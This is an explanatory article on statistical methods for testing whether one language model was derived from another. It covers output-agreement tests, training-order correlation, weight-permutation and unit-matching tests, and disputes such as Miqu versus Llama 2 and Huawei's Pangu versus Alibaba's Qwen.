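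In the table, precision is the proportion of the parents the test named that were correct. Recall is the proportion of fine-tuned models whose parent the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

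With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones. It could not have risen much further, because the true parent had the highest agreement in only 93% and 89% of cases, respectively. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the records, since the researchers inferred some of the smaller models' relationships from names, descriptions or similar weights.

When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, precision rose to nearly 100%. But they picked the false parents at random, and a random model is unlikely to be the one the tested model most resembles. In a real dispute, somebody has usually noticed a resemblance first, so a false parent may be harder to rule out.

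### When the controls are the wrong models

Precision fell as the number of prompts grew because the test's null hypothesis can be false even for unrelated models. The hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the alleged parent no more than with a control, not that the two models are independent. Suppose the suspect and the alleged parent are unrelated, but similar training data raise their agreement to 50%, compared with 48% for the closest control. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value is 0.19. With 10,000, it is 0.002, and the test gives a false positive.

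The p-value accounts only for the random choice of prompts, not for the choice of controls. Suppose a suspect is unrelated to the alleged parent and to ten controls, and nothing sets the alleged parent apart from the controls. With enough prompts, the test can detect any difference in agreement, however small, so the result depends only on which of the 11 models the suspect happens to resemble most. That will be the alleged parent one time in 11, so the false positive rate approaches 9%, although the nominal limit is 5%. The rate would be higher if the alleged parent's training data were more like the suspect's than the controls' training data were.

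Precision drops sharply when there are few controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used four random controls, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller models included some specialised for fields such as medicine or programming, and a programming model will agree with another programming model far more than with four general ones.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where matching answers falsely suggested that two models were related. EleutherAI trained two Pythia models separately on the same text collection, but removed duplicate documents for one of them. The two models gave the same token 79.8% of the time, while ten controls from other developers agreed with the first model at most 64.5% of the time. One fine-tuned version of the first model agreed with it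 only 77.1% of the time, less than the independently trained model did, so no threshold on agreement alone could classify both pairs correctly.

Kuditipudi and colleagues give a p-value of about 0.00001 for the independent pair, apparently from comparing 79.8% with the average and spread of the ten controls. With 1,000 prompts, the original z-test would give a z of 7.6 and a much smaller p-value.

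The test can also miss a real link if one of the controls is related to the suspect. Suppose the suspect agrees with its true parent on 60% of 3,000 prompts and with another fine-tuned version of that parent on 59%. The p-value is 0.21, so the test finds no link, even if every other control agrees with the suspect on only 35%. Investigators should therefore check the ancestry of their controls.

A good control would resemble the alleged parent in everything except ancestry. For the Pythia models, this would be a model trained separately on the same text. The bamboo-slip test of Llama 3-V had no such control, and none exists for most commercial models.

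Agreement also doesn't show which model is the parent, because μ is the same either way. If both models descend from a third that isn't in the comparison, the test may identify one of them as the other's parent.

### Several possible parents

An investigator often has a list of possible parents, and testing each one separately creates another multiple-comparisons problem. If each of 57 tests had a 5% false positive rate, an unrelated suspect would be linked to about three models on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false link would be 95%. To keep that chance below 5%, each test would need a p-value below about 0.0009.

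Nikolić and colleagues reduce the number of tests by first finding the model that agrees most with the suspect. If that model is a control, they report no parent. If it is a possible parent, they test whether it agrees with the suspect significantly more than every other model on the list does. This procedure can identify at most one parent. If the list includes both the parent and the grandparent, each acts as a related control for the other, and the test may identify neither.

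Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, return a set of possible ancestors instead. Their procedure, adapted from a method for choosing among forecasting models, has four steps:

1. Measure the average distance between the suspect and each candidate. The distance can be the proportion of prompts on which their next tokens differ, or a measure of the difference in meaning.
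2. Find the closest candidate and calculate how far its distance falls below the average for all candidates, relative to the variation between prompts.
3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which some candidate looks at least as close.
4. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, move the closest candidate into the set of possible ancestors and repeat the procedure with the rest. Otherwise, stop.

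The tests used 455 models from Hugging Face and 100,000 prompts. In one experiment, each suspect model had 50 candidate ancestors, including its parent and grandparent. The set selected from these candidates contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models, so it seldom included unrelated ones.

Qiu and colleagues also compared their method with Nikolić and colleagues' test on the collection of larger models. With one suspected parent, the new method had 99% precision and either 92% or 96% recall, depending on the distance measure. The older test had 97% precision and 89% recall. With many candidates, the older test did much worse, but Qiu and colleagues had run it separately on each candidate, which increases the chance of a false link.

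The 96% is an experimental result, and the accompanying proof covers a narrower case. Qiu and colleagues prove that, given enough prompts, the set will contain every true ancestor with a probability of at least 95%. But they define the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect, so the proof requires all of them to be equally close. Their measurements show that a model is usually closer to its parent than to its grandparent, so the proof doesn't apply to the experiment with two generations.

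The null hypothesis is also unrealistic, because it treats all the candidates as equally close to the suspect. Unrelated models differ in how often they agree with a suspect. The ten controls for the Pythia model, for example, had agreement rates from 49% to 65%. With 100,000 prompts, even a difference of one percentage point should be highly significant, yet the average p-value was above 0.85 when no ancestor was present. This is much better than the description of the test suggests, so the experiment would be worth repeating with candidates that share the suspect's training data.

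### The order of the training examples

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid controls by using a trait that unrelated models can share only by coincidence. Developers usually put their training examples in a random order. A model tends to retain recent examples better than earlier ones, so the finished model keeps a faint trace of that order. A fine-tuned copy inherits the trace, while a model trained separately has no connection with that order, even if its developer used the same examples.

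The investigator takes a sample of the original developer's training examples and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation, ρ, between these probabilities and the examples' positions in the training order. It compares ranks and lies between −1 and 1. If the suspect model is a copy, it should assign slightly higher probabilities to later examples, so ρ should be positive.

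To find how ρ varies by chance, the investigator can shuffle the recorded positions, say 999 times, and recalculate ρ each time. If the suspect is independent of the training run, the real order is another random order and is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. The chance that it gives the highest correlation is therefore exactly 1 in 1,000, whatever the examples are and whatever the suspect's developer trained on.

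Instead of running all these shuffles, Kuditipudi and colleagues convert ρ to a p-value with a standard formula for n examples:

t = ρ √( (n − 2) / (1 − ρ²) )

The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.02 gives a p-value of 0.26 with 1,000 examples but about one in eight billion with 100,000.

Some texts are more predictable than others, which can hide the trace. The researchers reduced this effect by dividing each text's probability by the probability from a reference model known to be independent. When they tested one Pythia model against its own training order, 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference model. The p-value fell to about 10⁻¹⁹ with a similar Pythia model as the reference, but only to 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3 8B. A poor reference model weakens the test but doesn't produce false links, as a poor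 control does.

### Results on Pythia and OLMo

The researchers tested 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 derived from OLMo, two model families whose training data and its order are public. According to the detailed results, 34 of these 41 models had p-values below one in 100 million.

Three of the Pythia models had p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64, so the test detected their ancestry weakly or not at all. All three had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with the typical probability they gave the correct next token falling from about 5% in the original model to about 1% or less. Heavy fine-tuning can therefore remove the trace of a shared ancestor, but in these cases it also damaged the model.

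Ordinary further training removed the trace more slowly. After an OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, a test for the order of its first pass through the data still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

The results were also as expected when Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the Pythia derivatives with training orders from runs those models did not descend from. The smallest of the 55 p-values was 0.014, close to the average of about 0.018 for the smallest of 55 independent p-values from unrelated models.

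One Pythia model was almost certainly mislabeled. Its name and documentation said that EleutherAI had trained it on the collection without duplicates. It showed no trace of that collection's order, which at first looked like a failure, but it matched the order of the other collection with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The main practical drawback is the number of queries required. According to the appendix, the samples contained 100,000 sequences for Pythia and 1 million or 5 million for OLMo. Each sequence was 64 tokens long, for a total of 6.4 million tokens for Pythia and up to 320 million for OLMo. The main text gives 100,000 and 5 million tokens, but these appear to be counts of sequences. For a commercial service, the researchers estimated that 64 million tokens would usually be enough for a p-value below 0.001. This would have cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1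 mini.

Many services return text without probabilities. In that case, the investigator can give the suspect the start of each training example and check whether it produces the correct next token. With 3 million examples and one attempt at each, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. Four attempts at each lowered the p-value to 0.0000006.

### When only the suspect's text is available

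Sometimes an investigator can't query the suspect model, for example when it writes posts for a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two tests for this situation.

The first test looks for short sequences of words that the suspect's text shares with the training data, and checks whether more of them come from late in training. It needs a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After 30% more training, the p-value with 19.2 million tokens was 0.044.

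The second test uses much less text but requires new training runs. The original developer returns to a late checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and repeats the rest of the training several times with the examples in different orders. If the suspect is a copy of the original, its text should be more probable under the original than under these retrained models. The retrained models differ from the original only in the order of their last examples, so they serve as controls, which the agreement test lacks.

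With very small models, 320 tokens of text gave p-values below 0.001. With the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, for which two suitable twins already existed, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. But fine-tuning quickly weakens this trace. In the small models, the test stopped working once the suspect had trained on additional documents equal to 1% of the original training data.

### Where each chance distribution comes from

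The four methods differ most in how they decide what unrelated models would do.

| Method | What it measures | Source of the chance distribution | Can similar training data create a false link? | Queries to the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yax and colleagues | How often two models give each continuation | None | Yes | 4,096 |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Agreement with the alleged parent and with controls | Random choice of prompts | Yes | 500 to 3,000 |
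| Qiu and colleagues | Distance from every candidate | Shuffling distances among candidates | Yes | 100,000 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Correlation with the training order | The developer's own random shuffle | No | 100,000 to 5 million sequences |

Like the 2007 tumour test of Begg and colleagues, the training-order test relies on every arrangement being equally likely. Begg and colleagues had to assume this for tumours, but the developer makes it true for a language model by shuffling the training data, so there are no marginal rates to estimate.

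The source of the chance distribution matters especially when an investigator searches for unknown descendants. If none of Hugging Face's 2.9 million repositories were related to a given parent, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still link about 145,000 of them to it. A p-value of one in 100 million would remain significant after such a search, because multiplying it by 2.9 million gives 0.029. Most of the Pythia and OLMo derivatives met this threshold. A z-test on agreement can produce equally small p-values, but multiplying them by the number of models does not correct for agreement caused by similar training data.

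A significant result in the training-order test shows that the suspect model depends in some way on the original training run. Shared data alone can't explain this, but the result doesn't prove that anyone copied the weights. The tests on text show that a model's writing carries traces of its training order, so a student model trained on enough of that writing might acquire them. Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments with derived models did not cover distillation from scratch, so they don't show how strong that effect would be.

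The test also requires the original training order, which most commercial developers keep secret. A developer can run the test privately, or disclose the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result. Outsiders would need proof that the developer recorded the order before examining the suspect model. Otherwise, the developer could sort the examples by the probabilities the suspect model assigns them and claim that this was the training order, which would give a perfect correlation with any model.

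## Miqu and Pangu: two disputed models tested through their weights

Few developers publish their training order, but many publish their weights, and some weights leak. An investigator who has the weights of two models can compare them directly, although separately trained models may still resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues found a way to work out from the weights alone how much resemblance to expect between such models, without a reference panel or anything like the marginal rate of a tumour mutation. Their test linked Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from one of Alibaba's, based on a simpler comparison that can't guarantee how much resemblance to expect from separate training.

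### Why the order of hidden units does not matter

A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's information separately. The feed-forward part contains thousands of hidden units. In Llama models, each unit j has three lists of weights. It reads the input x through two of them, gⱼ and uⱼ, and writes its result to the output through the third, dⱼ. The output is the sum over all the units:

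f(x) = Σ dⱼ s(gⱼ·x)(uⱼ·x)

where s is a fixed function. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If units 1 and 2 swap places and each takes its three lists along, the model gives exactly the same answers as before.

The order of the units is set by chance at initialisation. Developers draw every unit's starting weights from the same distribution, so all orders are equally likely. Ordinary training algorithms then apply the same rule to every unit, whatever its position, so if the units had started in a different order, the same training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. An algorithm that made larger adjustments to unit 1 than to unit 2 would break this symmetry, but developers rarely have a reason to use one.

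Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little, so unit 17 of the child still resembles unit 17 of the parent. In two separately trained models, unit 17 of one has no special connection with unit 17 of the other.

### Ninety-nine reordered copies

The null hypothesis of Zhu and colleagues is that the two models' weights are independent, which is true if their random initialisations were independent. The basic test has four steps:

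1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, for example by the total distance between them.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the first model to make a copy that behaves identically.
3. Measure how similar this copy is to the second model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 99 copies, then count how many are at least as similar to the second model as the original is.

If the models are independent, the original is just one of 100 equally likely versions of the first model, so it is equally likely to have any rank among them. If k copies are at least as similar as the original, the p-value is (1 + k)/100. With four such copies it is 0.05. With none it is 0.01, the smallest value that 99 copies can give. (When copies tie with the original, the published version breaks the ties at random.)

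This p-value is exact, whatever data the developers used. The proof also holds however the second model was made, so a developer who suspects a rival can rely on a low p-value without trusting the rival's account of how the model was trained.

Earlier researchers had concluded that the distance between two models' weights did not reliably indicate ancestry, because some related pairs were further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the same distance became reliable once they ranked it among the distances for reordered copies. These copies have the same weights as the original in a different order, and they provide a baseline for judging the distance.

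A p-value of 0.01 is still too weak for searching through many models. The researchers tested 141 unrelated pairs, and about 1.4 would reach 0.01 by chance. To get a p-value of one in a million, an investigator would have to compare billions of weights for each of 999,999 copies.

### Matching the units

Zhu and colleagues avoid the work of making copies by pairing up the units instead. In each layer, they pair every unit of the first model with a unit of the second so that the weights of paired units are as similar as possible overall. If the models are unrelated, every possible pairing is equally likely. If they are related, unit 1 should usually be paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.

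In a layer with five units, there are 120 ways to pair them, so unrelated models would line up perfectly one time in 120. With ten units, the chance is one in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units, so the test can detect an alignment that is far from perfect. It calculates the Spearman correlation between each unit's position and its partner's position, then converts this to a p-value with the same formula as the training-order test. With 10,000 units, a correlation of only 0.05 gives a p-value of about three in ten million.

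Each layer gives its own p-value. Reordering the units in one layer doesn't affect any other, so the p-values of unrelated models are independent. The researchers combine them with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. A p-value of 0.1 is weak evidence, but 32 layers with a p-value of 0.1 each would give a combined p-value of about one in 60 million.

### Results for 21 models

The researchers tested 21 models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama models, which makes 210 pairs. The matching test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. The table shows eight of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B, starting with the model whose outputs were closest to Llama 2's. The divergence column gives the logarithm of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ, so a lower number means more similar outputs.

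| Model | Derived from Llama 2? | Output divergence (log) | p-value with 99 copies | p-value with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | No | −10.40 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Orca 2 7B | Yes | −10.34 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
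| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The output divergence could not distinguish descendants from unrelated models. The model with outputs most like Llama 2's was the original Llama, which Meta had trained from a separate initialisation. Both weight tests classified all eight models correctly. The limit of 10⁻³⁰⁷ arises because the usual number format can't store much smaller values.

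Llemma is a hard case because it was fine-tuned from CodeLlama, which was itself fine-tuned from Llama 2. The researchers put the further training at 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as much as Llama 2's original training. Llemma's weights still clearly showed the order of Llama 2's hidden units.

A high p-value is also informative in the matching test, unlike in the tumour test, because the matching test detected all 69 related pairs. A p-value of 0.5 would therefore be strong evidence against descent, provided that nobody had deliberately disguised a copy.

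### Miqu and Llama 2

Miqu has 70 billion weights, so Zhu and colleagues compared it with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The p-value was again below 10⁻³⁰⁷. As a check, they compared Llama 2 with two other models of the same size and architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Writer's Palmyra-Fin, and got p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

The result rules out coincidence and shared training data, but it doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. The order is known from other evidence. Meta published Llama 2 before Miqu leaked, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in 2024 that the company had retrained the leaked model from Llama 2. The test confirmed the link he had admitted, and would have been just as conclusive if Mistral had denied it.

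### Why a distilled model counts as independent

Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a distilled student is independent of its teacher. This follows from the symmetry. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which would be exactly the same if the teacher's hidden units were in another order, so it cannot learn that order. On average, the student is therefore as similar to the teacher as to any reordered copy of the teacher, and its p-value is as likely to be 0.9 as 0.1.

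The same argument applies to shared training data, which contain no information about the order of a model's hidden units. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the 7-billion-weight OLMo architecture on the same text, with different initialisations and the examples in a different order. Matching the two models' weights after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens gave p-values of 0.64, 0.79, 0.71 and 0.82. When Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the answers of two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text, the models looked like close relatives, a mistake that a test of hidden-unit order avoids.

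An investigator with both sets of weights can therefore distinguish weight descent from distillation, which isn't possible from the models' answers alone. A very low p-value in this test points to weight descent, because distillation by itself can't produce one. A high p-value doesn't rule out distillation, which *modelDNA* describes as invisible to every method that compares weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested a different weight comparison on small models and found that it also separated fine-tuned and pruned descendants from distilled students.

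The word "distilled" in a model's name doesn't show whether the model is related to its teacher, because relatedness is defined by where the student's weights started, and a developer can both copy the teacher's weights and train on its outputs. Zhu and colleagues tested DistilGPT2 against its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-2, and found a clear link, with a value of about 10⁻⁶³. They had listed the pair as related in advance, presumably because DistilGPT2's developers started it from some of GPT-2's weights.

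Two models can also share an initialisation without any copying. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, trained four small models using two random seeds and two collections of text. Models with the same seed looked related even when trained on different text, while models with different seeds did not, even when trained on the same text. Developers often choose simple seeds, so two teams who used the same software, architecture and seed could in principle begin with identical weights. The p-value doesn't account for this coincidence, which is unlikely for large models from different companies because any difference in layer size or in the order in which the program draws random numbers would change the initial weights.

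### Disguised and pruned copies

The exact test relies on a copied model keeping its weights in the same order as its parent's. Someone hiding a copy could rearrange the weights without changing the model's answers, and the test would then miss the link. Rearranging them doesn't make a false accusation more likely, because the p-value is exact for unrelated models whatever was done to the second one. But a high p-value doesn't rule out copying if the developer had a reason to hide it.

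Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units. Each unit has two lists of weights for reading its input, and both lists have to move together if the unit moves. The researchers pair up the units of the two models twice, once by the activity that the first list produces and once by the activity that the second list produces. If one model descends from the other, the two pairings should largely match, even if somebody has rearranged the units. If the models are unrelated, there is no obvious reason for the pairings to agree.

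This test lacks the exact guarantee because reordering one model's units changes both pairings in the same way, which leaves their agreement unchanged. Every reordered copy would get the same score as the original, so ranking them would reveal nothing. The researchers convert the agreement to a number that looks like a p-value, but they can't prove that it is one.

The researchers instead ran the test on 141 pairs of unrelated models. The values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be for unrelated models. All the related pairs gave values at the computer's lower limit. The test also still worked when the researchers took a descendant of Llama 2 and replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with a newly trained layer twice as wide.

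There is less evidence about unrelated models trained on the same data, where an inexact test is most likely to go wrong. The two OLMo models had p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027 at the four checkpoints. The 0.027 is unremarkable among the 16 values that the researchers reported for this pair from four tests. The values fall at every step, but four unrelated numbers would do so one time in 24, so this may well be chance. The pair's 18 billion tokens of training are less than 1% of Llama 2's. Testing the pair after much longer training would show whether the decline continues.

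Comparing models layer by layer can also reveal which parts of a model somebody reused. Meta had reported that it made two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of it. The second test matched each layer of the 3-billion-weight model to the layer it came from in the larger one. The researchers counted a match only if the test gave a value below 0.0001, so across the 896 possible pairs of layers they would expect about 0.09 false matches if the values behave like p-values. The pruned layers had 8,192 hidden units instead of 14,336, and the remaining units came from throughout the original layer.

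StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a different design from Mistral 7B, but its developers took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. When Zhu and colleagues ran the matching test on individual components, they found links between the two models in the part that represents the vocabulary and in some of the attention weights.

### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. On 4 July HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, in which Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei had made Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling. Upcycling means turning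 an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, usually by copying its feed-forward layers to make the experts, and then training it further.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes the lab as saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also said Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The choice of chips is weak evidence about ancestry, since a developer can continue training a copied model on any hardware that can run it.

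HonestAGI also pointed to Huawei's published code, which still contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business news site TMTPost. Huawei replied that it follows open-source licences, and Yicai Global reports that the company acknowledged referring to other open-source code. Huawei's engineers had therefore worked with Alibaba's code, which makes the accusation somewhat more plausible before anyone looks at the weights, but as with Llama 3-V, shared code doesn't show where the weights came from.

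HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder reports that an archived copy remained available. TMTPost says its unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The argument depends on the weights of two published models, so the author's identity matters less than it would if the argument relied on testimony.

### The spread of the attention weights

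Yoon and colleagues use a much simpler method than Zhu and colleagues. An attention layer has four tables of weights, called query, key, value and output. For each table in each layer, Yoon and colleagues calculate the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights are spread around their average. This gives four curves for each model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They rescale each curve to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. If the models have different numbers of layers, they stretch the shorter curve to fit.

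The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of 12 models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

The researchers also checked some models with known parents. Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct from Llama 3.1 70B, and the two models' curves were almost identical. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B is a closer parallel to the accusation, because Alibaba made it by upcycling a smaller Qwen model. Its attention curves were also similar to its parent's.

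These examples show that descendants usually keep their parent's curves. For the accusation to hold, unrelated models must also rarely have such similar curves, which is harder to establish. The reordering argument can't establish it because layers, unlike hidden units, aren't interchangeable. Each layer works on the output of the one before it. Shuffling the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B would produce a model that no training run would produce, so the shuffled curves don't show what an unrelated model's curves would look like.

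Yoon and colleagues say they assessed significance with p-values for the correlations. The usual p-value for a correlation assumes that the true correlation is zero, but unrelated models typically score well above that. For two models with 48 layers, a correlation of 0.5, in the middle of the usual range for unrelated models, would have a p-value of about 0.0003. By this standard, most pairs of unrelated models would look related. The formula also treats the layers as separate observations, although neighbouring layers tend to have similar spreads.

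The background may be high partly because models with similar designs and training data develop in similar ways. In the experiment with four small models, Zhang found no significant link between models with different seeds, but their attention weights still had some patterns in common. Zhang suggests that models trained on the same data may develop similar attention features. This is the same problem as convergence in tumours, and it affects a summary such as the spread of a layer's weights much more than the arbitrary order of the hidden units.

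### How unusual is 0.927?

Without a symmetry to rely on, the chance distribution has to come from other models, and the test's result depends on which models are chosen. Yoon and colleagues report correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for most pairs in their comparison, but between 0.4 and 0.9 for pairs within the Qwen family.

A rough calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that 95% of unrelated pairs have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. After a standard transformation that makes correlations follow a bell curve more closely, 0.927 is more than seven standard deviations above the average, and an unrelated pair would score that high about once in ten trillion times. If 95% of unrelated pairs instead lie between 0.4 and 0.9, the same score is only 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and an unrelated pair would score that high about once in 200 times. The probability that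 Pangu would score this high with at least one of the 11 other models by chance would then be about 5%.

Neither figure is a real p-value, because a dozen models are too few to estimate a probability of one in ten trillion, and their pairs are not independent. The calculation does show that the argument depends on why some Qwen models score as high as 0.9. If Alibaba derived those models from one another, their scores are further examples of descent, and the lower range is the right one for unrelated models. If it trained them separately, then similar data and methods are enough to produce a score of 0.9, and 0.927 is much less surprising. Public information isn't always enough to tell which is true. For example, Zhang notes that Alibaba's technical report doesn't make clear whether Qwen2.5-7B is a continuation of Qwen2-7B.

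Even in the second case, we would still need to explain why Pangu resembles a Qwen model as much as the Qwen models resemble each other. Huawei and Alibaba could have used similar data and training settings, but they are different companies with different hardware, and nobody has shown that their methods were that close.

Another part of the argument is circular. Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, more than 17 times the further training that Llemma received. Yoon and colleagues say the resemblance shows how well their fingerprint survives such long training. That conclusion assumes that Pangu came from Qwen2.5-14B, which is what the resemblance was supposed to prove. If long training usually erased a parent model's curves, a high correlation would be weaker evidence of descent.

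Yoon and colleagues also compared the feed-forward layers. Pangu's curves were again very similar to those of Qwen2.5-14B, while Qwen2.5-14B's curves differed substantially from those of Qwen2-57B-A14B. This may be better evidence than the attention curves. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured a different property of each layer's weights in up to 499 models, and found that feed-forward layers distinguished separately trained models better than attention layers did. But Yoon and colleagues call the chance of such a resemblance "extremely low" without calculating it, and one contrasting pair isn't enough to tell how often unrelated models agree.

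### Measured false positive rates

Zhang later tested the attention curves of Yoon and colleagues, along with other methods, on LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated models. With the attention curves, 99.2% of related pairs scored above a threshold that 1% of unrelated pairs exceeded. A score above that threshold would therefore multiply the odds of descent by about 99, raising odds of 1 to 20, for example, to about 5 to 1.

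This is substantial evidence, though much weaker than two nearly identical curves suggest. It also may not apply fully to Pangu. Zhang points out that LeaFBench has no pruned or enlarged models, so most of its related pairs are probably easier cases than an ordinary model turned into a mixture of experts. A false positive rate that averages 1% over the whole collection could also be higher for models from companies with similar data and training methods.

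*modelDNA* combines the same attention curves with three other comparisons of the weights in a public tool. The tool gives each pair of models a probability of descent and reports a link only at 0.9 or above. In tests on 13 models with documented parents and on 107 unrelated pairs, the lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66, so the tool made no errors.

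The tool produced no false positives in 107 pairs, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.8%. The uncertainty is greater than this because the pairs reuse the same small group of models. The authors read the result as "no errors at this scale". They also left out pairs from the same family because many of those models really are related. The test therefore doesn't show how the tool treats two models that one developer trained separately. And since the tool combines four kinds of evidence, these results don't give a false positive rate for attention curves alone.

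Another of the tool's measures separates related from unrelated models much more clearly. It takes samples of individual weights from the same positions in both models and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the samples are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model with layers of the same size. Because unrelated models score close to 0, even a modest similarity would be strong evidence of a common ancestor. Related pairs are much harder to distinguish by their attention curves, since unrelated models already score 0.3 to 0.7 on that measure.

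Other measures give unrelated models even higher scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models' internal activity changes across the same set of inputs. *FNF* (2026) found that it gave high scores to models that were clearly unrelated. Zhang likewise found scores above 0.9 between some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which Meta and Alibaba had developed separately. A score of 0.9 can therefore mean almost certain descent on one measure and nothing on another. The *modelDNA* tool prints the scores of unrelated pairs next to every result because, in the Pangu dispute, people argued about 0.927 for days before they saw such scores beside it.

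### A p-value from the vocabulary

Zhang proposes a test that could suit a case like Pangu better. Every model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Pangu and Qwen divide text into tokens differently, but two such vocabularies still share thousands of tokens. The test finds the rotation that brings one model's embeddings of these shared tokens closest to the other's.

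If one model descends from the other, the best rotation should leave each number close to its original position, or move all the numbers to new positions in the same way for every token. Zhang measures how close the rotation is to such a reordering by a number c. If each embedding has n numbers, c is n for a perfect reordering and much smaller for unrelated models. The p-value then satisfies

log p ≤ log(n!) − c²/2

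The first term is a penalty for choosing the best of all n! possible reorderings after seeing the data. The second comes from the chance that a random rotation would be that close to one particular reordering.

To test this on a model with a new vocabulary, Zhang took Qwen2.5-0.5B, discarded its embeddings and trained it with a different tokenizer. For this model n is 896, so log(n!) is about 5,200 and c must exceed about 102 to count as evidence of a link. After 1.6 billion tokens c was 94.5, and the test found no link. After 3.3 billion tokens c was 179.6, which gives a p-value of roughly 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ (a natural logarithm of about −10,900). The new tokenizer therefore hid the ancestry only until the new embeddings had received some training.

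Adding random noise to the embeddings did not hide the model's origin either. Even when the noise lowered the model's score on a standard knowledge test almost to the level of guessing, c stayed above 99% of its maximum.

The test also found no significant link between some outwardly similar models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. It classified every pair in LeaFBench correctly, and any threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given the same results.

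Such tiny p-values are less trustworthy than those of Zhu and colleagues. Zhang's formula assumes that for unrelated models every rotation is equally likely, but the accompanying proof covers only embeddings at their random starting values, before training. Common training algorithms such as Adam adjust each number separately, so they preserve the symmetry between positions but not between rotations. If training tends to make a few positions unusually large in every model, unrelated models could align somewhat better than the formula allows. The figure of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ is therefore not reliable as a literal probability, though the gap between related and unrelated pairs was so wide that this hardly affects the verdicts.

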